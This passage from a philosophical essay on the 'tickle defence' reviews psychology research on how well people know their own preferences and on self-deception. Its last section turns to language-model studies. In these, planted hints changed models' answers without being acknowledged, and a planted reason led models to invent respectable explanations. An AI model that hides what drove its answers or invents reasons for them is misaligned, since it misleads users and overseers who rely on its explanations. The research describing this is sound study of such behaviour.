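The correlation for her first answer is calculated from how far each weight is from its set's average. These differences are 0.4, 0 and −0.4 for the fitted weights and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for the reported ones. Multiplying them in pairs, one from each set, and adding the products gives 0.20. Dividing that by 0.212, the square root of the product of the two sets' sums of squares, gives 0.94.

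A correlation this high still leaves room for a significant mistake. Anna's reported weights give the large home a value of 0.7 and the tiny one 0.8, so she would expect to choose the tiny one, but she turns it down 88% of the time. The correlation would also stay the same if she added 0.2 to all her answers. It measures whether she knows which attributes matter more and roughly by how much, but she could still be wrong about a close trade-off. So it helps to look also at the average gap between reported and fitted weights, which for Anna is 0.17.

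### What the older studies assumed

Psychologists were already comparing stated and fitted weights in the 1960s. Their studies asked people for a series of judgements, often more than 100, and estimated the fitted weights by linear regression (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024, *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*). The results were mixed, and many people seemed to have limited insight into their own judgements.

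These studies generally assumed that everyone considers all the attributes, gives each a weight and adds up the results, as Anna does. But many people take shortcuts. Someone might just count the attributes on which each home is better and choose the one with the higher count. Being slightly larger then counts as much in a home's favour as being far larger. A model based on how much the homes differ on each attribute will get her weights wrong, so if she describes them correctly, she will seem to lack insight.

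Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the researcher and the chooser both try to reconstruct how the chooser decided, the researcher with statistics and the chooser by answering questions. If their accounts differ, either could be wrong. The mismatch may come from the questions, for instance if they don't let the chooser say that she only counted advantages.

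These errors usually make people look less accurate than they are, because random mistakes in the fitted weights pull the correlation towards zero. They also seem to have been common. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested for shortcuts and found that only 40% of people used the method that earlier researchers had attributed to everyone.

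### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues recruited 300 people for each of three studies, matching the US population in age, race and gender. They excluded people who seemed inattentive or confused, which left between 235 and 251 in each study. In the first two studies, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described both homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. Everyone in the first study saw the same pairs, while the researchers generated new pairs for each person in the second. In the third study, people chose between real films that differed in things like plot and dialogue, and later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

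Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. They also read about three shortcuts and said whether they had used each:

- choosing on the basis of a single attribute
- giving the same weight to every attribute that counts
- noting which option is better on an attribute, but not by how much

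People can use these shortcuts alone, in combination or not at all, which gives six possible methods of choosing. The experimenters fitted a model of each method to each person's choices. They tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

To compare reported with fitted weights, the experimenters averaged each person's three kinds of answer, giving most influence to the kind that suited the method the person had probably used. Someone who chose homes only by size could get a perfect correlation just by naming size. Other ways of analysing the weights gave similar results.

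| | Homes, same pairs | Homes, new pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for a person's three weightiest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Average gap between reported and fitted weights | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

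About half the people in the home studies used only one attribute, but the second row shows that they don't account for the high correlations. The correlation also persisted when the experimenters looked only at the attributes that mattered most, though it fell to 0.42 for films. This suggests that people knew more than just which attributes they had ignored. The film study is probably the better guide to ordinary decisions, because only 15% of people in it used a single attribute and the choices had a real, if minor, consequence. Its results are good but much less impressive than those for homes.

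The experimenters also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results of the home studies, and on average the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. Specialists evidently underestimated how well people know their own weights, at least in a task like this.

The specialists were almost exactly right about the methods, predicting that 36% of people would identify theirs. Someone guessing at random would be right about 17% of the time, so people did two to three times better than chance. But more than half were wrong about some part of how they had decided. This matters to the tickle defence if a common cause can affect how people decide without affecting what they want. Suppose the lesion made people count the advantages of each option without considering how large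 they were. A smoker might know exactly how much she cared about pleasure, company and health and still not realise she was deciding this way. Her decision to smoke would then be evidence that she had the lesion.

### What observers could work out

Morris and colleagues gave their observers much more information than outsiders had in the 1977 observer comparison, who had to guess without seeing the job applicant's file. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicking the option that person had chosen each time, and then answered the same questions about how that person had chosen. Unlike the original participants, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

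The observers' answers correlated with the fitted weights at an average of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. Choosers were also between a quarter and a third more likely than observers to identify the whole method correctly. This is good evidence that people know something about their own choices that someone watching them doesn't. But it doesn't show that they know more than any outsider could work out, because the answers the experimenters treated as right were a computer model's estimates, based only on the choices.

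The choosers' advantage might also come from something other than introspection, such as remembering having hated a small flat. Morris and colleagues found two reasons to doubt that this explains the whole difference. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched. Both checks are indirect, since someone's dislike of small flats may have little to do with her age or how often she has moved.

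The tickle defence doesn't much depend on the answer. Khan's derivation requires the agent to be certain of her beliefs and desires, however she came to know them. Someone who remembers hating small flats knows this before she chooses, so memory can take the place of introspection. If she learned her preferences by watching herself choose, she would learn them too late for the first few choices. But by the hundredth she would have 99 earlier choices to learn from, and a woman who has smoked for twenty years has far more.

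### Motives and self-image

Wanting a large kitchen is quite different from wanting a cigarette. Ryan Carlson, who also worked on the home and film studies, and his colleagues studied desires more directly in *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*. In five experiments with 2,191 people, they compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Some choices involved helping others, where people may care about how they look to themselves, and some did not. *Self-inferred desires to benefit self and other*, by Carlson, Yu and Crockett, gives an example of such choices. In that study, 71 people repeatedly chose whether to benefit themselves or a charity financially, and were asked how strong their desires were both during and after the choices.

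In the five experiments, people's reports of their motives correlated strongly with their choices and were more accurate than observers' guesses. In two of the experiments, the researchers changed how much people cared about others. The reports changed to match the new preferences, so people weren't just repeating a fixed opinion of themselves.

These two experiments are the closest parallel so far to the smoking lesion. An outside cause changed people's desires, their choices reflected the change, and they could report the desires. Completing the parallel would require checking, as in the French wine example, whether people who reported equally strong desires made the same choices regardless of whether the researchers had altered their preferences.

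The researchers also found that people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to misstate how much they wanted to help others. A smoker who is ashamed of her craving might misstate it too, so high average accuracy doesn't guarantee accuracy about desires people disapprove of. This bias would be less worrying for the tickle defence if these people knew their real motives and were only reluctant to admit them. Comparing reports with choices can't settle whether they knew, because people may give the same answer whether they are deceiving the researcher or themselves.

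### Noticing one's own biases

An attribute weight describes how much a feature of the options matters to someone. Things people don't care about also affect their choices. In the anchoring effect, for instance, people give higher estimates after seeing a high number. In the decoy effect, an option looks more attractive when the experimenter adds another that is plainly worse than it.

Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, exposed 727 people in two studies to 11 influences of this kind and asked whether and how each had affected them. The correlation between reported and actual influence was between 0.3 and 0.45. Even the higher figure means that people's reports account for only about a fifth of the variation in how strongly the biases affected them, though many participants were almost perfectly accurate. These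 results are better than the 1977 experiments would suggest. The correlations are lower than those for homes and films, but the figures aren't strictly comparable, because the home and film studies measured how well each person ranked nine attributes.

Some evidence suggests that people can notice even the biases in their own vision. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, briefly showed people between 11 and 100 dots and asked how many there were. People tend to guess too low, and when asked in which direction they had erred, the participants answered correctly. In a second experiment, people adjusted one circle to match another whose apparent size depended on the circles around it. In a third, they marked the place where a swimming fish had vanished, and tended to put it too far along the fish's path. In the last two experiments, people could tell to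 some extent in which direction they had erred on a given trial.

The answers about dots could come from a general belief that people underestimate crowds. The other two experiments are harder to explain this way, because someone couldn't work out from a general belief how her error varied from one trial to the next. Those two experiments suggest that people can sometimes notice a process that Nisbett and Wilson would have expected to be hidden from them.

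This makes it more plausible that a smoker could notice the pull of a ringing phone. But people in the vision experiments judged their errors only after making an estimate. If they had known while estimating that their answers were too low, they could presumably have raised them. They may have discovered the bias only when someone asked about it, and by the equivalent point the smoker would already have lit up.

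### Conditions that may have helped

People in the home and film studies were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it. In *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, Morris (2025) suggests that people may miss events in their own minds because their attention is elsewhere, just as people busy with another task in a famous experiment failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. He suggests they could notice these mental events if they paid attention, though he says the evidence is still circumstantial. If he is right, people who choose a home without such an instruction may know less about how they are choosing.

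The instruction is less of a problem for the tickle defence, because Eells's decision maker is supposed to monitor his deliberation. Someone wondering whether smoking is a sign of disease also has a good reason to examine her desire to smoke. The home studies may therefore be a fair test of the agent Eells had in mind, even if they exaggerate how well people usually know themselves.

The number of choices may also have helped. Cash and Oppenheimer warn that making more than 100 choices tires people and pushes them to rely on a single attribute, which is easier to report. They use a technique from market research that needs only about a dozen choices. It can also detect a preference for a house that is neither too small nor too large, whereas the models fitted to the 100 choices assume that more of an attribute is always better or always worse. In their first study, people made 14 choices,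 each among three homes with six attributes, then described the weights they had used, and repeated the exercise a day or two later. The measures of self-knowledge were reliable across the two sessions. In a later study, people who knew their weights better also made choices they were happier with.

The tables of attributes also gave participants an advantage. People looking for a home usually visit it or see photographs, without a list of the nine attributes that might matter. Someone who dislikes a flat because its hallway is dark may only feel that the place is gloomy. In the experiment, she would see a score for light, if light was on the list, and the questions afterwards would remind her of it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't listed explicitly.

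Accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is measurement error, because a correlation based on nine attributes is imprecise. Differences in how people chose, how well the models fitted and how well people understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of it. Reasoning ability and many other measures did not reliably predict who would be accurate. Neither did a questionnaire about insight into oneself, so people's feeling that they know their own minds is not a reliable sign that they do.

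### Influences outside the list

Despite these reservations, this design comes closer than the earlier ones to testing the access requirement, because an attribute weight is a fair measure of how much someone wants something. Anna's weight of 0.8 for size plays much the same part in her decision as the value of 1 the smoker gives to smoking without cancer. To report her weight accurately, Anna only has to know how much she cares about size, not why.

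The timing requirement is harder to assess, because people reported their weights after making all their choices. This is a less serious problem than in the choice blindness experiments, because if people's weights are stable, a report after the hundredth choice also describes what they want before the next one. An experimenter could check this by asking people for their weights after 50 choices and comparing these reports with weights fitted only to the remaining 50.

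The method can't test the route requirement, because the model includes only the attributes that the experimenters listed. Anything else that affects a choice will usually look like inconsistency. Suppose the lesion makes people favour whichever home appears on the right. Morris and colleagues randomised the positions of the homes, so over 100 choices this would hardly affect the estimated weights for size or quiet, and would mainly lower β. Someone with the lesion could report her weights perfectly without knowing that position was affecting her choices.

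Her choices would still be evidence about the lesion. Suppose two homes are equally good by her weights, and people with the lesion choose the one on the right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for everyone else. If 20% of people have the lesion, the probability that she has it is about 26% if she chooses the one on the right and 13% if she chooses the one on the left.

The experimenters could add position to the model and ask people about it, but first they would have to suspect that it mattered. Morris and colleagues suggest a way round part of this problem. Other researchers have found that subtle visual cues can change how people choose between options with several attributes, so an experimenter could introduce such a cue and see whether people correctly report the change. For the tickle defence, she should also check whether the cue still affects the choices of people who report the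 same weights.

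## People who act to get good news and deny it

In most of the experiments described so far, people had little to gain from being wrong about themselves, but the smoker in the lesion case has something to gain. If she notices that she wants a cigarette, she should put the probability that she has the lesion at 69%, and if she can convince herself that she doesn't want one, she can put it at 3%. Her craving is bad news, so she may prefer not to notice it. Psychologists have studied this kind of temptation by giving people the chance to do something that seems to indicate good health but does nothing to produce it.

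### The cold-water experiment

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until they could no longer stand it. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology*, the students thought the study was about athletics, and most lasted 30 or 40 seconds. They then rode an exercise bike and repeated the test.

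Between the two trials, the experimenters told the students a made-up story that people have one of two types of heart, one linked to a long, healthy life and the other to heart disease and an early death. Half the students heard a version in which people with the healthy type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard a version in which they can bear it for less time.

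The story has the same structure as the smoking lesion. A person's type of heart affects both how long she lasts in the water and how long she lives, so lasting the right amount of time is good news about her lifespan but can't lengthen it. On the second trial, students who thought a longer time was the healthy sign kept their arms in about 12 seconds longer on average, while those who thought a shorter time was healthy took them out about 8 seconds sooner. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, numbness or practice can't explain the difference. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, report that most of the students shifted towards the good news and describe them as "cheating on their own diagnosis".

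The experimenters then asked the students whether they had deliberately changed how long they held on. PsyBlog reports that 29 denied it and nine admitted it, though many of the nine admitted it only indirectly, by claiming that the water had changed temperature. About 60% of those who denied it concluded that they had the healthy type of heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it.

These numbers are small. If the percentages stand for 17 of 29 and 2 of 9, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in eight. Some of the denials must have been true, since not everyone shifted. A majority of 38 is at least 20, and only nine students admitted trying, so at least 11 shifted in the favourable direction and denied it. Even some of those 11 may have shifted by accident. The averages show that the story affected the students as a group, but not which of them were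 wrong about themselves.

### Why the good news depends on overlooking the effort

Suppose half of all people have the healthy heart, and exercise raises tolerance in 75% of people with the healthy heart and 25% of people without it. Suppose also that half of the people whose tolerance doesn't rise make themselves hold on longer anyway, whichever heart they have. If someone lasted longer, what she should conclude about her heart depends on what she knows about how she did it.

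| What she knows about her longer time | Probability that her heart is healthy |
|---|---|
| She made no extra effort | 0.75 |
| She can't tell whether she made an effort | 0.58 |
| She made herself hold on | 0.25 |

She started at 0.50. Making herself hold on is rewarding only if she overlooks the effort. If she knows she made it, she has learned that her tolerance didn't rise, so she ends up with worse news than she started with.

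The tickle defence leads to the same conclusion. In the experimenters' story, a person's heart affects how long she lasts by affecting how well she bears the cold, so the tickle is how hard the water is to bear. If she notices that it is as hard to bear as before, holding on for another ten seconds gives her no evidence about her heart, and an evidential decision theorist has no reason to do it. Most of the students who admitted trying seem to have reasoned roughly this way, because few of them thought they had the healthy heart even after holding on or pulling out to get that news.

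The students who denied trying are the problem for the defence. Presumably they all knew that they wanted a healthy heart, and the defence allows them to be wrong about whether this wish affected how long they lasted. But they also denied trying to hold on, and trying is a state of mind, much like an intention. If they were sincere, they lacked the access to their own states of mind that the defence requires, in just the kind of case for which Eells designed it. Their ignorance also differed from that of the shoppers who didn't know that position had affected them, because the students' desire for good news both influenced them and gave them a reason not to notice its influence.

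### Were the students sincere?

The students may have known what they were doing and kept quiet because they wanted to look healthy in front of the experimenters. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence that the deniers had deceived themselves, although PsyBlog treats it as a sign that they had. A student who lied about her effort in order to seem healthy would also say that she thought her heart was healthy. An experimenter could learn more by offering students a bet on the result of a heart scan. Those who secretly knew they had cheated should be less willing to bet on a healthy heart.

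The effort may also have been too slight to notice. There is no definite moment at which cold water becomes unbearable, so a student could wait a little longer without deciding to. Twelve seconds does seem a lot to overlook when one's arm hurts, since it is about a third of the time most students lasted at first. But Quattrone and Tversky suggested that people think of pain thresholds as outside their control, which would make it hard for them to believe they had shifted their own on purpose.

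The water may also have become easier to bear. People often feel less pain after taking a dummy painkiller, and a student who hoped she had a healthy heart may have felt less pain because she expected the cold to bother her less. Her denial would then have been true. She would have known how much the water hurt and been wrong only about why it hurt less, so the access requirement would have been met. The students rated their pain during the task, so comparing their ratings after the same number of seconds in each trial could help show whether this happened. But a student who was pretending could have adjusted her ratings too.

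Even if the deniers were sincere, philosophers disagree about what was going on in their minds. Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of them believed they hadn't tried to shift their tolerance and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains that a paradox arises if self-deception requires two contradictory beliefs, since it seems impossible to believe a thing and its opposite in full awareness. Quattrone and Tversky avoided the paradox by supposing that the deniers were unaware of one of the beliefs.

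The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks the hidden belief is unnecessary. In *Real Self-Deception* (1998), he describes a woman, Ann, who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love, but believes she simply wants to be a lawyer. Ann can act on the first desire without believing at any level that she is doing so. Similarly, a student who wants good news and thinks a longer time would be good news may hold on for longer without believing, consciously or unconsciously, that she is trying to.

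Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifts a person's tolerance must register both the natural level and the faked one. This seems too strong. A student who has become more reluctant to take her arm out will last longer, even if no part of her works out when she would otherwise have stopped.

Better evidence comes from a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. When asked whether a target was present, he denied seeing those on the left, but he answered much faster than when there was no target anywhere. He apparently stopped searching because he had detected the target. This shows that a person can register something and deny it, at least after brain damage. An earlier experiment by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim is harder to interpret. People who failed to recognise recordings of their own voice often showed a skin response, as if they had recognised it. Mele points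 out that a bodily reaction isn't necessarily a belief, and that other researchers found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

Both accounts are a problem for the tickle defence. If the student has a hidden belief that she is trying, she can't use it to work out what her behaviour means. On Mele's account, she has no such belief.

### Later experiments on denied effort

Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, ran an experiment similar to the cold-water one. Women took a pain tolerance test that supposedly indicated how good their skin would be in future. They changed their tolerance in the favourable direction, but their ratings of their own effort shifted in the opposite direction. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where people searched for hidden pictures and the experimenters linked their performance to self-control.

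If the effort had been too slight to notice, the ratings should have shown no difference. Instead they went in the wrong direction, which suggests that people were either hiding the effort or misjudging it in their own favour. Reduced pain could explain the ratings in the first experiment, because a woman who finds the test less painful needs less effort to last longer. It is a less natural explanation of the second, since searching for pictures doesn't hurt. The search task therefore makes self-deception more plausible, though people could still have knowingly given false effort ratings out of politeness, as the students could have done with their denials.

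Fernbach and colleagues explain denied effort by saying that people divide their belief between two possible causes of what they did, their own choice and something outside their control, and put more weight on whichever suits them. A person can get most of the good news without fooling herself completely. In the example above, she puts the probability of a healthy heart at 0.75 if she is sure that she lasted longer without effort, and at 0.65 if she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she made herself hold on.

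Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain such behaviour with a formula. The total value of an act x, such as spending x seconds in the water, is

V(x) = u(x, θ) + λ Σ v(θ′) P(θ′ | x)

Here θ is the trait that the act reveals, the person's sensitivity to cold. The first term is what she gets from the act itself, mostly discomfort. The second is the pleasure or pain of what she learns about herself from the act. For each possible value θ′ of the trait, v(θ′) is how good she would feel to discover that value, and P(θ′ | x) is the probability of that value given the act. λ is how much she cares about such news.

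The second term uses the probability of a state given the act, as the evidential formula does. But people who behave this way aren't necessarily evidential decision theorists. Holding on can reassure a student even though it can't improve her heart, and a causal decision theorist who values that reassurance may think it worth a few seconds of pain. We can't tell from the cold-water experiment which motive the students had.

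The model also assumes that people can't discover the trait by introspection. If they could, they would learn nothing new about it from their acts. So the model can explain why people without introspective access to a trait would try to influence the evidence about it, but it can't show that they lack that access.

In their own experiment, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec had people compete at a categorisation task and repeatedly assess how well they were doing. The assessments couldn't improve anyone's performance, but they could make people feel more likely to win. How much people deceived themselves depended on the financial incentives, and those who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec presume that these people were unaware of deceiving themselves, while people who did it more no longer found their own statements convincing. If that is right, people's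 awareness of their own self-deception is a matter of degree, and they are more likely to notice it when they overdo it.

### Voting as a sign of how others will vote

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment concerned voting as an indication of what other people will do. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about who decides elections. The details here come from Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of student notes. The students imagined supporting one of two parties, each with 4 million supporters, in a country with 4 million independents. Under one theory, both parties' supporters turn out at equal rates and the independents decide the result. Under the other, the independents split evenly and the party that gets more of its supporters to the polls wins.

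One vote has the same direct effect under both theories. But under the second, a student's decision to vote is a sign that people like her will vote too, and therefore that her party will win. Students who read the second theory were more likely to say they would vote.

This looks like evidential reasoning, but Wikisum adds that these students were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters. That belief is a mistake about causes, and a causal decision theorist who held it would also vote. The students were also answering a hypothetical question, and people who say they would vote don't always do it. The experiment doesn't test self-knowledge, but the tickle defence applies to it. A student who notices that she is keen to vote already has some evidence that people like her are keen, so actually voting adds little further evidence.

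### Choices as interventions

Other experiments suggest that people don't usually treat their choices as signs. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but if you push the needle down with your finger, its position isn't evidence about the weather. Pushing the needle is an intervention, an act that breaks the link between a thing and its usual causes. *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) proposes that people who deliberate imagine their options as interventions. *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments that support this proposal. In the first two, people based their choices on the causal structure of the situation described to them.

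A smoker who thinks of her choice as an intervention doesn't treat it as evidence that she has the lesion, so both decision theories advise her to smoke. This reasoning doesn't require her to examine her desires, which makes it an attractive alternative to the tickle defence. But she has to be right that the lesion doesn't influence her choice. If the lesion caused the desire she acts on, her choice isn't an intervention, and someone who doesn't know about that desire should still treat the choice as evidence that she has the lesion.

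In *The Chances of Choices*, the philosopher Reuben Stern argues that even an intervention can be evidence about things it doesn't affect if the agent already knows something about its effects. Suppose the smoker knows that she will soon have a cough, which either smoking or the lesion could cause. If she abstains, the lesion becomes the more likely explanation, so abstaining is bad news about the lesion even if nothing in her past influenced the choice.

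If people see their choices as interventions, it is puzzling that the cold-water students took theirs as a diagnosis. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) suggest that people sometimes intervene and then treat what they did as something they merely observed, but only when the situation is unclear enough. In their four experiments, people tracked dots on a screen and learned that speed was a sign of high or low intelligence. They deceived themselves when feedback on their performance was vague, but not when it was precise.

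This is reassuring about the smoker, up to a point. Lasting 45 seconds in cold water can feel like something that happened to you, whereas lighting a cigarette is plainly something you did. But people also seem to look for good news in deliberate choices. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe an unpublished study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch in which shoppers would pay relatively more for something virtuous, such as an apple, when the alternatives included cookies. Choosing an apple is a sign of self-control when the alternative is a cookie, but not when it is organic pasta.

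It is also easier to be vague about a desire than about an act. A smoker who turns down a cigarette knows she turned it down, but she may be able to persuade herself that she didn't much want it. If she succeeds, she will think she is much less likely to have the lesion than she really is.

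## Whether language models report what drove their answers

It is hard to tell whether the cold-water students were sincere, partly because nobody could put the same student through the same trial without the story about hearts. With a language model, researchers can make this comparison by giving identical copies the same question with and without a suspected influence. They can also train a preference into a model, keep a record of it, and ask the model about it in a conversation where the model has made no choices.

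A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token is added to the text so far and becomes part of the input for the next (Cetoli 2026, *Sleight of Word Benchmark*). Developers train the model on a vast amount of text, which sets billions of internal numbers called parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which adjusts the parameters to make the model's output more like those examples.

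When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates an explanation the same way it generated the answer. The explanation may draw on whatever produced the answer, or it may be the kind that usually accompanies such an answer, which the model could write even if the answer had a different source. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares such explanations to those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants and of split-brain patients. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is closer to what the tickle defence requires, because it exists before the choice.

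### Hints that change the answer

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues planted biases in the questions they gave to models, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers in worked examples, or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The biases changed the models' answers, and the models wrote reasoning that supported the new answers without mentioning the biases. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design.

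*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes that study and a 2025 study in which Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief.

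Young then tried the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints changed 10,276 answers. In these cases, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint least often for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash (39.7%) and most often for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9%). Some of the difference from the 2025 figures may come from how the answers were scored, since three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

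These rates compare quite well with those for people. Only about a third of the students in the word-pair experiment and about a third of Maier's participants acknowledged the planted influence. But the models had an advantage, because the hint was still in their input while they wrote, whereas Maier's participants had to notice the cord and remember it.

Models also seem to mention some hints more readily than others. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's own data, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress what they have recognised. But a final answer may omit the hint because it is a summary, and a keyword match in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model credited the hint with influencing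 its answer.

Whether a model's failure to mention a hint matters to the tickle defence depends on how the hint changed its answer. In an example from *CRoS* (2026), seven models correctly answer 1 to a number-sequence problem, then switch to 0 when a hint suggests it. Most justify 0 without mentioning the hint. The hint may have led a model to something like a belief that 0 was right, and the model may have answered 0 because of that belief. Leaving out the hint would then be as harmless to the defence as the omission by Maier's participants. But if the hint settled the answer directly and the model wrote the justification to fit, the route requirement fails.

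Researchers can separate these cases by interfering with the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Young reports that Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. The answer depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others, so there is probably no single answer to whether models meet the route requirement.

Anthropic says the "verbalized reasoning" of a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, "is a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". This is a developer's overall judgement of its own product. It also applies a lower standard than the hint tests, because reasoning can predict what a model will do without listing everything that influenced it. The tickle defence needs something closer to this lower standard, provided no common cause influences the answer by another path.

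### A sentence about religion

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that nobody had planted. Their program proposes features of a loan application, a CV or a university application that might affect a decision. For each feature, it writes two versions of each document that differ in that feature. The program flags a feature that shifts a model's decisions if the model cites that feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

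Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate, for example, was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model rejected the first, citing too much debt for the applicant's income. It approved the second on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed.

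The effect is small, and the 12.4% includes any decisions that changed in the opposite direction, and those changes may have had nothing to do with religion. The method also cannot show how often models leave influences out, because it discards the ones they mention. Nisbett and Wilson's hand-picked situations had a similar drawback.

A model that reads one application has no other version to compare it with, like the couple who saw their restaurant under only one level of lighting, so it is not surprising that the model missed the influence of the sentence about religion. Its stated reason may still have been true but incomplete. The sentence may have changed the model's assessment of the debt, much as the teacher's coldness changed what students thought of his accent. The route requirement holds if the decision followed from that assessment, but not if the model decided first and then reinterpreted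 the debt to fit. Arcuschin and colleagues examined only the models' inputs and outputs, so their results are compatible with both.

### Explanations after the answer

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a reason in the model's own chain of thought rather than a hint in the question. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, the models included an expected item, such as Einstein in this list, more than 99% of the time. The researchers planted an instruction to leave him out, along with either an extreme reason, that the model hated humans, or a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

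| Model | Still listed the item (extreme reason) | Still listed the item (plausible reason) | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 44% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 7% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 14% | 1% | 14% |

When the models didn't disclose the real reason, they typically made up a respectable one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The follow-up questions apparently include cases where the model had listed the item anyway, so DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates may be too low.

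The models may have withheld the reason instead of losing track of it. All three disclosed the plausible reason more often than the extreme one, and internal patterns that the researchers associate with deception and flattery were strongly active during the invented explanations. At least one reply accurately described the planted instruction. Carlson and colleagues found that people also misreport motives that fall short of their own standards. Either way, the reason appeared in the chain of thought before the answer, and the answer usually matched it. The models misreported the reason only after answering, and the tickle defence requires nothing of them by then.

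*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) also collected explanations, this time from six leading models, which tried to identify an answer written by a 17-year-old and explained their mistakes after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 used words like "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and the stereotype also affected its judgements the most. The paper takes this as a sign that such explanations are plausible text and don't reveal the process behind the judgement. But if the explanations were accurate, the model most affected by the stereotype should mention it most, so the result fits accurate reports at least as well. With only six models, it could also be a coincidence.

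### Choosing for Macbeth

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to the studies of homes and films. The researchers invented 100 decision makers, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers then fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples included which flat Macbeth would choose but not his weights.

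After this training, each model made 50 new choices for every character. Weights fitted to these choices correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows how well these answers correlated with the fitted weights.

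| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained to report the weights of other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The untrained models correspond to the observers in the human studies. Because the weights were random, these models could not infer them from common sense about flats. The trained models did much better, although a correlation of 0.54 means that their reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. Practice at reporting raised this to about 55%. It also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

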